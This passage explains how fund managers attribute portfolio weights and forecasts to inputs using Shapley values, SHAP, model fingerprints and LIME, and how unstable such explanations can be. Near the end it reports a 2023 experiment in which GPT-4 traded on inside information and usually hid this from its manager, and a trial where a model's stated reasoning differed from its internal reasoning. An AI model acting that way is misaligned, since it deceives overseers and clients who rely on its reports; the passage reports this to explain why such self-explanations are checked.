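Landais and colleagues offer a model for such a report. Their example portfolio invests in shares and bonds through other funds, and each row of their table shows what makes up one fund's weight. A European index fund has a weight of 25.9%, of which 17.5 points come from copying the client's long-term allocation and 6.2 from the investment committee's current views. Another 3.8 points come from a rule that 30% of the portfolio must be in sustainable investments, and the fund's expected performance after fees subtracts 1.6. A global bond fund would have had a weight of 18.4% from copying the long-term allocation, but views, limits and other adjustments reduced it to zero.

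An exact breakdown can still be hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the example, limits reduced the weight of one euro bond fund by 4.3 points. The researchers split that reduction among the three limits responsible and got +484.4, −21.7 and −467.0 points. The bond funds were such close substitutes that correcting one position required huge offsetting positions in the others.

They suggest showing the limits as a single total, or reassigning the large offsetting amounts to whatever caused the breach. Reassignment makes the table easier to read but changes the explanation. Before reassignment, a negative view on euro government bonds took 37.0 points off one fund and 2.5 off another. Afterwards, it took off 18.8 and 14.5, although both funds had a weight of zero throughout. A report should therefore state which method it uses and, as with return attribution, use it consistently.

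For the pump maker in the imaginary European fund, the core of a report might look like this:

| Source of the weight | % of the fund |
|---|---|
| Weight in the benchmark | 0.4 |
| Own forecast (+1.5% over the month) | +1.6 |
| Risk shared with other holdings | −1.0 |
| Minimum for industrial companies | +0.5 |
| Trading costs | −0.1 |
| Weight held | 1.4 |

The report should also name every binding limit and give its shadow price, since the client may have set the limit and can decide whether it is worth the cost. It should include the previous weight of 0.9%, because readers can't interpret the cost line without it.

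Finally, it should include a few reruns, because the table's lines cannot be used to predict what would happen if something changed. Subtracting the forecast's 1.6 points would leave a weight of −0.2%, which is impossible in a fund that cannot sell short, whereas a rerun with a forecast of zero might give 0.2%. A rerun without the industrial minimum might give 0.9%, which would show the client that the fund bought more shares that day only because of the minimum.

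### When the model outputs weights directly

Liang and colleagues tested a network and a tree-based model, both end-to-end models that produce no forecast. They were trained to raise the portfolio's Sharpe ratio after costs. Each model turns a share's recent price behaviour into a raw weight. Further steps then remove exposure to common factors and rescale the whole portfolio to a fixed size. A change in other shares' raw weights can therefore change a share's final weight, even when nothing about that share has changed.

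Without a forecast, nobody can tell whether a position reflects a view about the company or a hedge. If a network had produced the −25% weight in the distiller without one, its owner could not tell whether the weight came from an expected fall in the distiller's price or from a large position in the brewer. An analyst can also measure how often forecasts turn out to be wrong, whereas a weight is an action and has no single outcome to compare it with.

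Running the formula backwards gives the forecasts that would justify the weights. Landais and colleagues do this to turn an investment committee's preferred positions into returns that an optimiser can use, but it can mislead as an explanation of a network. For the drinks fund, λΣw gives implied forecasts of +1% for the brewer and −1% for the distiller. The distiller's actual forecast was +1%, and the two-point difference is the shadow price of a limit that the backward calculation leaves out. The method also requires someone to choose λ and Σ, which the network may never have used.

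A better approach is to rerun the model with one thing changed and report how the weight moves. Liang and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and multiply a feature by a chosen number before feeding it in. They standardise the features, so multiplying by zero gives every company the average value, and multiplying by 0.5 halves each company's distance from the average. Suppose an end-to-end network had given the pump maker its 1.4% weight, and setting trading volume to its average reduced this to 0.6%. The manager could then say that the weight depended heavily on trading volume, without claiming to know how the network evaluated the company. SHAP can also split the weight among all the features at once, just as it splits a forecast.

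Limits are harder to test. If the system applies a limit as a final step after the network, the manager can remove that step and rerun the rest. But if the network learned to respect the limit during training, or if trading costs were part of the training objective, the manager would have to retrain the network without them, and the new network might differ in other ways too. The manager should report whether the test used the original network or a retrained one, since only a rerun of the original describes the network that chose the position.

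Reruns also disagree when two changes interact. Moehle and colleagues give an example in which a portfolio returns 5% with two components of its investment process switched off, 12% with only the first on, 8% with only the second on, and 11% with both. Together, the components add six points, but the credit each receives depends on how the analyst arranges the reruns:

| How the analyst arranges the reruns | First component | Second component | Total |
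|---|---|---|---|
| Switch each on alone | +7 | +3 | 10 |
| Switch each off alone | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| Switch on the first, then the second | +7 | −1 | 6 |
| Switch on the second, then the first | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | +5 | +1 | 6 |

Moehle and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it adds up to the right total and does not depend on the order of the components. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, since ten components have 1,024 combinations, but random sampling gives a good approximation. Explaining one day's weight takes much less computation than explaining a year's return, because each run covers only a single day. For a client, though, a single rerun is often more useful than a Shapley value, because a statement such as "Without this limit we would hold 0.9%" describes a portfolio the fund could have held, while an average over many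 combinations does not.

An explanation of the weight may not show how a feature affects the investor's return. Liang and colleagues traced each feature's effect from the weights to turnover, costs and the Sharpe ratio. Some fast-changing signals contributed little to the weights but caused a lot of trading, so they could raise returns before costs but lower them after costs. Only about 10% of the yearly estimates of a feature's effect on the Sharpe ratio were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, so one year's estimate for a single feature is not very reliable.

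The estimates were more useful when averaged over several years. The researchers used these averages to strengthen some features and weaken others in later periods, without retraining the network. The network's average daily turnover roughly halved, to 13.0%, and its Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because it traded less.

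## Explaining a forecast by the model's inputs

A position report like the pump maker's uses the 1.5% forecast without explaining it. Managers explain the forecast itself with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features. A common method uses the Shapley value, which averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The same averaging can divide a portfolio's return among parts of an investment process.

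### Shapley values

Suppose a model has only two features, value and momentum. Each is a score in standard deviations from the average company, so a share with a value score of 1 is one standard deviation cheaper than average. The model forecasts each share's return relative to the benchmark, in per cent:

forecast = 1.0 × value + 0.5 × momentum + 1.0 × value × momentum

Real machine-learning models are too large to write out like this, but a short formula makes each method's output easy to check.

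A share that scores 1 on both value and momentum has a forecast of 2.5%. If the two scores are unrelated across companies, the average forecast is zero for all shares, 1.0% for those with a value score of 1, and 0.5% for those with a momentum score of 1. Value alone therefore adds 1.0 percentage points and momentum alone adds 0.5, but together they add 2.5. The extra 1.0 comes from their interaction, because in this model cheapness raises the forecast by more when the share's price has also been rising.

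The credit for the interaction depends on which feature comes first. If value comes first, it adds 1.0 and momentum then adds 1.5. If momentum comes first, it adds 0.5 and value then adds 2.0. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives value 1.5 and momentum 1.0.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature a is:

φₐ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. The number of features in the group is |S|, and v(S) is the forecast based on those features alone. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when feature a is added to the group, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly that group comes before a.

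Li, Li and Turkington (2026), in *Model Fingerprint*, give an example with three features, in which a model predicts the price of a house from its location, floor area and age. This house is downtown:

| Already known | Predicted price | Added by the location | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250,000 | $50,000 | 1/3 |
| Floor area | $270,000 | $80,000 | 1/6 |
| Age | $260,000 | $60,000 | 1/6 |
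| Floor area and age | $290,000 | $90,000 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the third column is $70,000. The same calculation gives $40,000 for floor area and $20,000 for age. Adding these three amounts to the average price of $250,000 gives the prediction of $380,000.

The case for this formula is that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the forecast minus the model's average forecast.
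- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the forecast gets no credit.
- Additivity: if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, a feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

Additivity helps funds that average several models, because they can average the credits too. However, the axioms do not define v(S), and a model trained on 200 features cannot forecast from only three. One could train a separate model for every group of features, but this is almost never feasible.

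### SHAP and its faster versions

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method (2017) keeps the trained model and averages over the missing features. To find what the value score alone adds, an analyst gives the model this share's value score along with the momentum scores of many other companies, and averages the forecasts. When features are correlated, the analyst can reasonably choose those other scores in more than one way, and the choice can change the credit each feature receives.

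SHAP still has to evaluate 2ⁿ groups of features. With 20 features that is about a million groups for each forecast, and with 200 the number has 61 digits. Analysts therefore use faster versions:

| Version | Suitable models | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SHAP | Linear models | Calculates credits directly from the coefficients, assuming unrelated features |
| Tree SHAP | Decision trees and combinations of them | Follows the branches of the trees to get exact values |
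| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Passes contributions back through the network's layers |
| Kernel SHAP | Any model | Samples some of the groups and fits a weighted regression |

Tree SHAP is fast and exact, which gives funds a practical reason to prefer tree-based models. With neural networks, they usually have to accept an approximation.

A SHAP value describes one forecast and is not a general rule about the feature. Suppose a second share is just as cheap as the first but has a momentum score of −1. Its forecast is −0.5%, with +0.5 from value and −1.0 from momentum. Value adds only a third as much as it did for the first share, even though the two are equally cheap. A client who learns that value added 1.5 points to one holding therefore cannot assume that it did the same for another.

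### The model fingerprint

SHAP's 1.5 for value combines what cheapness adds by itself with its half of the interaction. Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, proposed reporting these parts separately. Their model fingerprint first measures the effect of each feature alone, then what each pair adds beyond its two separate effects, and then what larger groups add beyond that. For a whole model, it reports the average size of each effect, ignoring its sign. If the scores in the two-feature example follow a normal distribution, the fingerprint is:

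| Effect | On this share's forecast | Average size across all shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | +1.0 | 0.80 |
| Momentum alone | +0.5 | 0.40 |
| Value and momentum together | +1.0 | 0.64 |

The method also splits each feature's separate effect into linear and nonlinear parts. An analyst plots the average forecast at each level of the feature and fits a straight line to the resulting curve. The line is the linear part, and the gap between the line and the curve is the nonlinear part. In this example, the separate effects are straight lines, so the nonlinear parts are zero.

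The 2020 study applied the method to currencies. Li and colleagues trained a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a gradient boosting model (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and a neural network to forecast monthly returns for pairs of the ten largest currencies. The models used five features. Four compared the two countries or their currencies: the gap in interest rates, the past year's currency return, a five-year measure of cheapness, and the gap in stock-market returns. The fifth, turbulence, measured how unusual recent currency movements were.

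All three fingerprints showed the same strongest interaction, between interest rates and turbulence. The models favoured currencies with higher interest rates in calm markets, as carry traders do, but did the reverse in turbulent ones. A ranking of features would have shown that both mattered, but not that the fund might reverse its positions in a crisis, which a risk committee would want to know.

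The researchers also broke down the models' performance by forming portfolios from the linear effects alone and then adding the other effects in stages. In 2002, the pair interactions alone would have caused a large loss in all three models, but interactions among three or more features prevented it.

In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues proved that a fingerprint's feature totals always equal SHAP values. A feature's total is its separate effect plus half of each pair interaction it is part of, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. For value, the total is 1.0 plus half of 1.0, or 1.5. For the house, location adds $50,000 alone, $30,000 more in combination with floor area and $10,000 more in combination with age, and there is no three-way interaction. Its total is $50,000 + $15,000 + $5,000 = $70,000, as before. The proof shows that both methods add up the same partial forecasts,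 v(S), with the same weights. A fund that already reports SHAP values could therefore add a fingerprint without changing its totals.

A full fingerprint takes as long to calculate as exact SHAP. The 2026 paper proposes a low-order approximation, which calculates only the effects of small groups, such as single features and pairs, and combines all other effects into one remainder. For 200 features, there are 20,100 single features and pairs. Their effects are unchanged, but each feature's total now depends on how the remainder is shared, and the researchers divide it equally. This breaks the dummy axiom, because a feature that the model ignores gets a share, and the totals no longer equal SHAP's.

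For California house prices, predicted from eight features, single features and pairs accounted for about 97% of the prediction. That is encouraging, but larger groups can matter a good deal in some months, as the 2002 currency episode shows. A manager who uses the approximation should therefore report the size of the remainder for the forecast being explained. The speed advantage is also smaller than the paper's conclusion implies. The conclusion lists Deep SHAP among the methods whose running time grows exponentially, but its running time grew much more slowly in the paper's own timing test.

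### A simple stand-in for a complex model

Another approach is to fit a simple model to the complex model's forecasts and explain the simple one. The best-known version is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro and co-authors introduced in 2016. As Demirbaga and Xu (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

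L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and L measures how much g's forecasts differ from f's near the share in question. π gives more weight to examples that closely resemble the share. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of features that g uses.

To apply this, an analyst makes up many slightly altered copies of the share, runs the complex model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results. In the two-feature example, this gives:

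forecast ≈ −1.0 + 2.0 × value + 1.5 × momentum

LIME's coefficients differ from the SHAP values of 1.5 and 1.0 because LIME estimates how the forecast would change if the share became slightly cheaper, while SHAP compares the share with an average one. LIME's figures are more useful to a portfolio manager who wants to know what might change the forecast. But the stand-in is reliable only for shares similar to this one. For an average company, it gives −1.0%, while the model forecasts zero. The result can also depend on how widely the analyst spreads the altered copies.

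Demirbaga and Xu used LIME and SHAP to explain four kinds of model, each trained on 209 characteristics of US companies. The two methods mostly agreed on which features mattered to each model. The tree-based models relied mainly on past prices and volatility, while the neural network and a model that compares each company with its nearest equivalents relied more on company fundamentals. The paper reports that its best model explained 76% of the variation in monthly share returns, which is implausibly high, so the study is weak evidence of what predicts returns. It still shows that an explanation such as "the AI liked this share because of its momentum" may be true of one model and false of another trained on the same data.

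### Models built to be readable

If the firm uses a readable model in the first place, it doesn't need a separate explanation method. One common type is the generalised additive model. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives its form as:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each term depends on one feature, or sometimes a pair. An analyst can plot a single-feature term as a curve and a two-feature term as a coloured grid, then read each term's contribution to any forecast from the charts. The two-feature example is a model of this kind, with two straight lines and one grid. The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, learns the curves and grids from data by adding up many small trees.

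The main argument for such models is that an explanation produced after the fact for a complex model may be wrong. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for this point and concludes that readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions. An additive model avoids this problem because its breakdown is the calculation that produced the forecast.

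Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models perform worse where interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) accepts that readable models can perform worse, but considers explainable boosting machines comparable to the leading boosted-tree models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that explainable boosting machines match complex models while remaining completely readable.

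The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) did best at predicting quantities, such as a return. A poor result from a single decision tree is therefore weak evidence against readable models in general.

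Few of these comparisons involve investment returns, which are much harder to predict than most outcomes in standard datasets. In the currency study, the ratio of return to risk on the training data was 1.24 for gradient boosting, 1.08 for the neural network, 0.73 for the random forest and 0.70 for the linear model. On new data from January 2016 to March 2019, the linear model's ratio was 0.94 and the three complex models' ratios were between 0.95 and 0.99. This suggests that much of the advantage gradient boosting and the neural network had on the training data came from overfitting. However, a ratio measured over 39 months has a standard error of more than 0.5, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The study also used only five features, which left few interactions for the complex models to find.

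In Esakia and Goltz's tests of share selection, neural networks clearly outperformed a linear model under realistic conditions. Robeco's *Quant chart* (2023) also says numerous studies have found that machine-learning models often outperform linear ones. But a linear model is the simplest readable alternative, and an explainable boosting machine can learn many of the curves and pair interactions that a linear model misses. Liang and colleagues mention one study of these machines in finance, in which Bell and co-authors (2026) applied them to corporate bond returns.

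A readable model probably loses little accuracy when single features and pairs of features account for most of the forecast, but nobody has settled how much it loses for a fund with hundreds of features. A fund can measure the loss by training a readable model and a complex one on the same data and comparing their returns after trading costs. If the complex model earns an extra 0.1% a year, a client may well prefer the readable one.

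Being able to read a model doesn't prove that its patterns are real. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* notes that several additive models can predict about equally well while showing noticeably different curves. Two such models might both forecast the pump maker's return accurately, one with a steep curve for trading volume and the other with a nearly flat one. Each curve would accurately describe its own model without establishing why the shares rose.

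### How fund managers say they use these tools

*The signals beneath the surface*, by the Swiss asset manager Vontobel, describes a stock-picking model that uses boosted trees and more than 200 features. Vontobel adds up the SHAP values in groups such as growth, profit and valuation, because a chart showing every feature would be hard to read. At the end of October 2025, growth had the largest effect on the model's forecast for the drug company Roche. Growth's contribution had changed sharply around the end of July, shortly after Roche reported improved half-year results.

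Vontobel also combines SHAP values across sectors. In healthcare, profit-related features mattered most in the first half of 2025, and growth-related features mattered most later. This could alert a client to a change in the model's behaviour that would not be visible in any single holding. But according to the article's disclaimer, the methods it describes do not refer to any strategy on offer, so the article is not evidence of what Vontobel's clients receive.

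Grouping features makes a report shorter but can hide large effects that cancel out. If sales growth adds 0.9 points to a forecast and earnings growth subtracts 0.8, the growth group shows only +0.1. A reader would conclude that growth hardly mattered, although a small revision to either figure could change the forecast considerably. The report could avoid this by also naming the features with the largest positive and negative effects in each group.

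Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, gives a simpler illustration: a 4% forecast made up of 2% from value, 1% from momentum and 1% from quality. It also plots SHAP values from a boosted-tree model trained on shares in the MSCI World index from 1986 to 2022. One chart covers distance to default, a measure of how far a company is from failing to pay its debts. A small increase in this distance raised the forecast considerably for companies close to default but made little difference for safe ones. A second chart shows that recent price momentum mattered more for companies close to default. These charts show some of the same nonlinear effects and interactions as a fingerprint does.

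Robeco describes this as turning a black box into a glass box. Researchers usually reserve the term "glass box" for models that people can read directly, such as explainable boosting machines. A client who hears the term should ask which meaning the manager intends, because adding SHAP charts to a boosted-tree model doesn't make the model any simpler.

For the pump maker, a short report might break the 1.5% forecast into +1.2 points from trading volume, +0.1 from the price-to-earnings ratio and +0.2 from everything else. This would explain the forecast on the day the fund bought the shares, but it wouldn't show whether using trading volume as an input made the client any money.

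### From forecasts to results

To find that out, an analyst has to apply the same method to the portfolio's results. Moehle and colleagues do this for whole components of an investment process, such as a return signal or a risk limit. In their method, v(S) is the return, risk or turnover the portfolio would have had with only the components in S switched on.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit among components that meets four requirements. First, the credits plus a baseline must add up to the actual result. Second, the baseline must equal the result with every component switched off. Third, components that have the same effect must get the same credit. Fourth, if a component's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its credit must not fall.

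The researchers' main example is a simulated US share fund with seven components: five return signals, an adjustment for capital gains tax, and a 2% limit on risk relative to the benchmark. The fund's actual risk was 2.0%. Switching on each component alone and adding up the effects gave 14.7%, because a single signal with no limit led to a very risky portfolio. Switching off each component in turn gave a total of −1.0%, because removing one signal barely changed the risk when the other four still pushed the portfolio up to the limit. The Shapley values added up to exactly 2.0%, the fund's actual risk.

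The fund ran with all seven components, so a backtest has to simulate how it would have performed with some of them left out. Moehle and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution can only be as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator underestimates trading costs, for instance, a signal that trades heavily will get too much credit. A SHAP breakdown of a forecast doesn't have this problem because it involves no market outcomes.

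### Tracing each feature to the Sharpe ratio

Liang and colleagues extend the analysis to individual features. Their boosted trees and neural network traded shares in 346 large US companies. Each year, they retrained both models on the previous five years of data, using the last of those years to choose settings. The models traded on the part of each share's return that five common factors could not explain, using 18 features that describe its recent path, its volatility and how easily the share trades. The researchers charged 5 basis points (0.05%) on every purchase and sale, so replacing the whole portfolio would cost 0.10%.

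For each feature, they measure how much a result would change if the feature's strength increased slightly:

φᵢ(Q) = ∂Q/∂λᵢ, at λᵢ = 1

Q is the result, such as turnover or the Sharpe ratio, and λᵢ is the number that multiplies feature i before it enters the trained model. The calculation runs in stages from the weights to the Sharpe ratio. At the return stage:

effect on return after costs = effect on return before costs − cost rate × effect on turnover

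Suppose a feature adds 0.010% to a day's return before costs but raises turnover by 30% of the portfolio. The extra trades cost 0.015%, so the feature loses 0.005% after costs. This happened often in the neural network. Of its 18 features, 13 improved the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only six did after. The latest unexplained return and the model's estimate of the next one both helped before costs but were among the most harmful features after costs.

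The researchers used SHAP values to estimate the first step, from features to weights. A SHAP value can differ from the effect of a small change when features interact, as in the two-feature example (1.5 against 2.0 for value). The researchers therefore compared their final figures with Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio itself, estimated directly from more than 500 sampled combinations of features. The correlation was about 0.76 for the trees and 0.90 for the network. The faster method is a good guide to which features helped or hurt, especially for the network, but individual figures can differ noticeably from the direct estimates.

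The researchers then adjusted each feature's strength for the following year, and a single year's estimate could change it by up to half. In some versions, they let the changes accumulate from year to year or averaged them across both models.

| Model and adjustment | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs | Average daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, unadjusted | 1.02 | 0.62 | 13.2% |
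| Trees, previous year only | 1.06 | 0.67 | 12.9% |
| Trees, accumulated and averaged across models | 1.17 | 0.76 | 14.1% |
| Network, unadjusted | 1.31 | 0.58 | 26.7% |
| Network, previous year only | 1.29 | 0.68 | 22.0% |
| Network, accumulated | 1.15 | 0.83 | 13.0% |

The attributions contained useful information about the future. All eight versions that Liang and colleagues tried improved the Sharpe ratio after costs, and seven improvements were statistically significant, one only at the 10% level. With changes accumulated and averaged across models, alpha after costs rose from just over 1% a year to 1.85% for the trees and 2.23% for the network, and both became statistically significant.

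The network's gain came mainly from trading less, so a manager considering this method should check whether a simple limit on turnover would work as well. The trees' turnover hardly changed, and their gain came from a higher Sharpe ratio before costs.

### What an annual report can say about a feature

A client report usually covers one year, which is too short to judge most features. Only about 10% of the yearly Sharpe-ratio estimates by Liang and colleagues were significant, or one or two of the 18 features in a typical year. Chance alone would produce 5%, so roughly half of the significant results could be false alarms.

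Claims that a feature made money are particularly weak. For the network after costs, 10 of the 342 yearly estimates were significantly positive, when chance alone would produce eight or nine. The evidence that some features lost money is stronger, since 23 estimates were significantly negative. An annual letter naming the three features that "added most to performance" would mostly describe luck, even if every figure in it were correct.

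A feature's effect on turnover is much steadier than its effect on the Sharpe ratio after costs. From one year to the next, the effect on turnover kept the same sign 84% of the time for the trees and 88% for the network. The effect on the Sharpe ratio did so only 56% and 53% of the time, little better than chance. Adding up several years generally made the pattern across features more consistent, but the study has only five overlapping comparisons at its longest horizon of eight years.

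An annual report can therefore state which features most affected the fund's positions and turnover that year. It should estimate their effect on returns over a longer period and include a margin of error. The pump maker's fund might write: "Trading volume had the largest effect on our positions this year. Over the past six years, we estimate that it added 0.2% a year to returns after costs, but the true figure could be from −0.3% to +0.7%."

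## Checking whether an explanation is true

The pump maker's report attributes 1.2 of the forecast's 1.5 points to trading volume. This explanation is plausible, meaning that a knowledgeable reader would find it convincing, because rising volume after a company reports its results can mean that investors are changing their minds about it. But a faithful explanation reports what produced the forecast, and this one may not. It would be just as plausible if the model had relied on the company's low debt instead.

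A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility unaided, but the only way to check its faithfulness is to experiment on the model. A firm that has kept the model and its data can rerun last March's decision with one fact changed. This gives the model an advantage over the human manager in Paul O'Brien's objection, whose stated reason nobody can verify.

### Two features that always agree

Correlated features cause much of the trouble. As an extreme case, suppose a fund buys each company's return over the past month from two data suppliers, and the two figures, x₁ and x₂, are always identical. They average zero across all companies, and for one company both are 1%. One model forecasts 2x₁ and another forecasts x₁ + x₂. Both forecast 2% for this company and agree on every other company, so their track records will never differ.

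SHAP fills in missing features by averaging over other companies, and it has two main versions. Interventional SHAP draws the missing values from any company, as if the features were unrelated. Observational SHAP draws them only from companies that match this one on the features already known. The two versions divide the 2% differently:

| Model | Forecast | Interventional credit (x₁, x₂) | Observational credit (x₁, x₂) |
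|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2% | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

For a linear model, a feature's interventional credit is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. In the first model, that is 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 0 × 1 = 0 for x₂. In the observational version, learning that x₂ is 1% also reveals that x₁ is 1%, so the expected forecast is 2%. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets all the credit, and each gets 1 when averaged over both orders.

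Interventional SHAP measures how much the forecast would change if we changed one feature and left the others alone. Observational SHAP measures how much knowing that feature changes the forecast we expect. If the first supplier's data feed failed and sent a zero, the first model's forecast would drop from 2% to zero and the second's to 1%, a difference that shows up only in the interventional credits.

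In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a simple model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order that SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because in such a model the interventional ranking starts with the features whose resetting changes the prediction most. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40.

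A manager explaining why a model made a forecast should normally use the interventional version of SHAP, because the observational version can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, and observational SHAP still gave that feature credit because it was correlated with others in the model. This misrepresents how the model works, but it can help reveal that a model is indirectly using information its developers meant to exclude.

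The interventional version also has a weakness, because it tests the model on companies that cannot exist. A company with a price-to-earnings ratio of 10 has yearly earnings equal to 10% of its share price. If a model uses both figures as features, interventional SHAP may combine a ratio of 10 with earnings of 2% of the price. No such company appeared in the training data, so the model's forecast for one is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the credits. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational version in risk management for this reason, while Janzing and co-authors recommended the interventional one for almost all uses.

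Developers can also use these impossible companies to manipulate an explanation. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to recognise made-up inputs and use harmless features for them. The model then trades on one set of features while SHAP reports another. A manager could also mislead clients without rigging a model this way, by training many equally accurate models and keeping the one whose explanations look best.

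Model fingerprints have the same ambiguity because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, there is no unique way to define a forecast based on only some of the features. With observational averaging, the fingerprint of the model 2x₁ would show an effect of 2 for each feature alone and an interaction of −2, although the formula contains no interaction. A report that gives SHAP values or a fingerprint should therefore name the version it uses.

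### When retraining changes the reasons

Few features are perfectly correlated, but a typical fund uses many that nearly are, such as a share's return over 11 months and over 12. Training usually involves random choices, such as which companies each decision tree learns from, and these can determine which of two similar features a model relies on. A number called the seed sets these choices, so retraining with a new seed can change the explanation for a forecast while leaving the forecast almost unchanged.

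To measure how often this happens, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They then compared the SHAP rankings of features whose correlation was above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the figure was 93%. A large dataset can have hundreds of pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for it to be counted, so these percentages do not show how often the main reason for a decision changes.

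Their lending experiments come closer to that. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, they trained 25 models and identified each model's main reason for every rejection. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. But on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no pair of correlated features was unstable. Those features differed clearly in importance. For example, the borrower's age counted about three times as much as the length of their credit history. Reasons become unstable when features are both correlated and about equally important.

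Stock-selection models probably have more of this problem than the Lending Club model, because they tend to use more features, many calculated from the same prices, and the patterns they look for are weaker. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) lists related findings in finance, including volatility models that forecast equally well but behave differently, and conflicting forecasts of how much lenders will recover from defaulted loans. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which studies financial time series, concludes that when models with different explanations fit equally well, the data alone cannot justify any one model's explanation.

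A manager can eliminate the instability by fixing the random seed or by removing the random choices from training. Caraker and colleagues found that boosted trees trained without random sampling gave identical rankings every time. But when they trained 50 such models, each on a different 80% of the data, the rankings differed. A fund that retrains every month on new data would face the same problem.

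The explanation method can also add instability. Kernel SHAP samples only some groups of features, and *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) gives an example in which three runs on the same case, with the same settings, did not pick the same four features. Retraining the model usually causes more instability than this. Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on tumour measurements, and 11% of feature pairs swapped places in more than 10% of runs. Larger samples reduced this to 4%. When they retrained the network instead, the figure was 87%.

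Comparing an explanation with one from a second method does not settle whether it is true. LIME and SHAP gave different figures for the two-feature model of value and momentum because they measure different things, and neither was wrong. Caraker and colleagues also compared SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts. On the tumour data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance.

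### Why no ranking can fix this

Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are correlated in this way, no method can produce rankings that are all three of faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that they never leave two features tied. In the example of the two data suppliers, suppose one round of training produces the model 2x₁ and the next produces 2x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it changes with retraining. A stable ranking must either be wrong about at least one of the models or call the features equal.

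Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), cited by Caraker and colleagues, showed that SHAP can also rank features wrongly, even in models built from simple true-or-false logic, where the correct answer is known.

The usual remedy is to accept that the features are tied. Caraker and colleagues average the size of each feature's SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and report features as interchangeable when the averages don't separate them. In the loan simulation, this gave every rejected applicant a stable main reason, though 12.3% of cases had a tie between kinds of income. Even 25 models may be too few when features are very similar. In data on Taiwanese credit cards, the bills for two successive months still swapped ranks 16% of the time.

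The averaged explanation describes 25 models, but perhaps only one of them chose the fund's position. The fund can avoid this mismatch by trading on the average forecast of all 25, because the average of their SHAP credits then faithfully explains that forecast. Otherwise, the manager can report a total for the correlated group. In the two-supplier example, "Last month's return added two points" is true of both models, whichever version of SHAP the manager uses.

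### Reasons that a language model writes

Some trading systems use a large language model, which can write a reason for each trade in plain English. These reasons are easier to read than SHAP charts, and many firms will be tempted to pass them on to clients. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, treats the model's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record".

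In a 2023 experiment, researchers put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, pressured it to perform and gave it inside information. GPT-4 traded on the information in most runs and usually concealed this from its manager. In Alpha Arena, a more recent trial with real money, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives and gave a justification and a confidence score with each decision. Their confidence scores did not track their performance, and in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

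AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested self-explanations in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. Four small open models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. The researchers also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task to see which way each feature had actually pushed the estimates.

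| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
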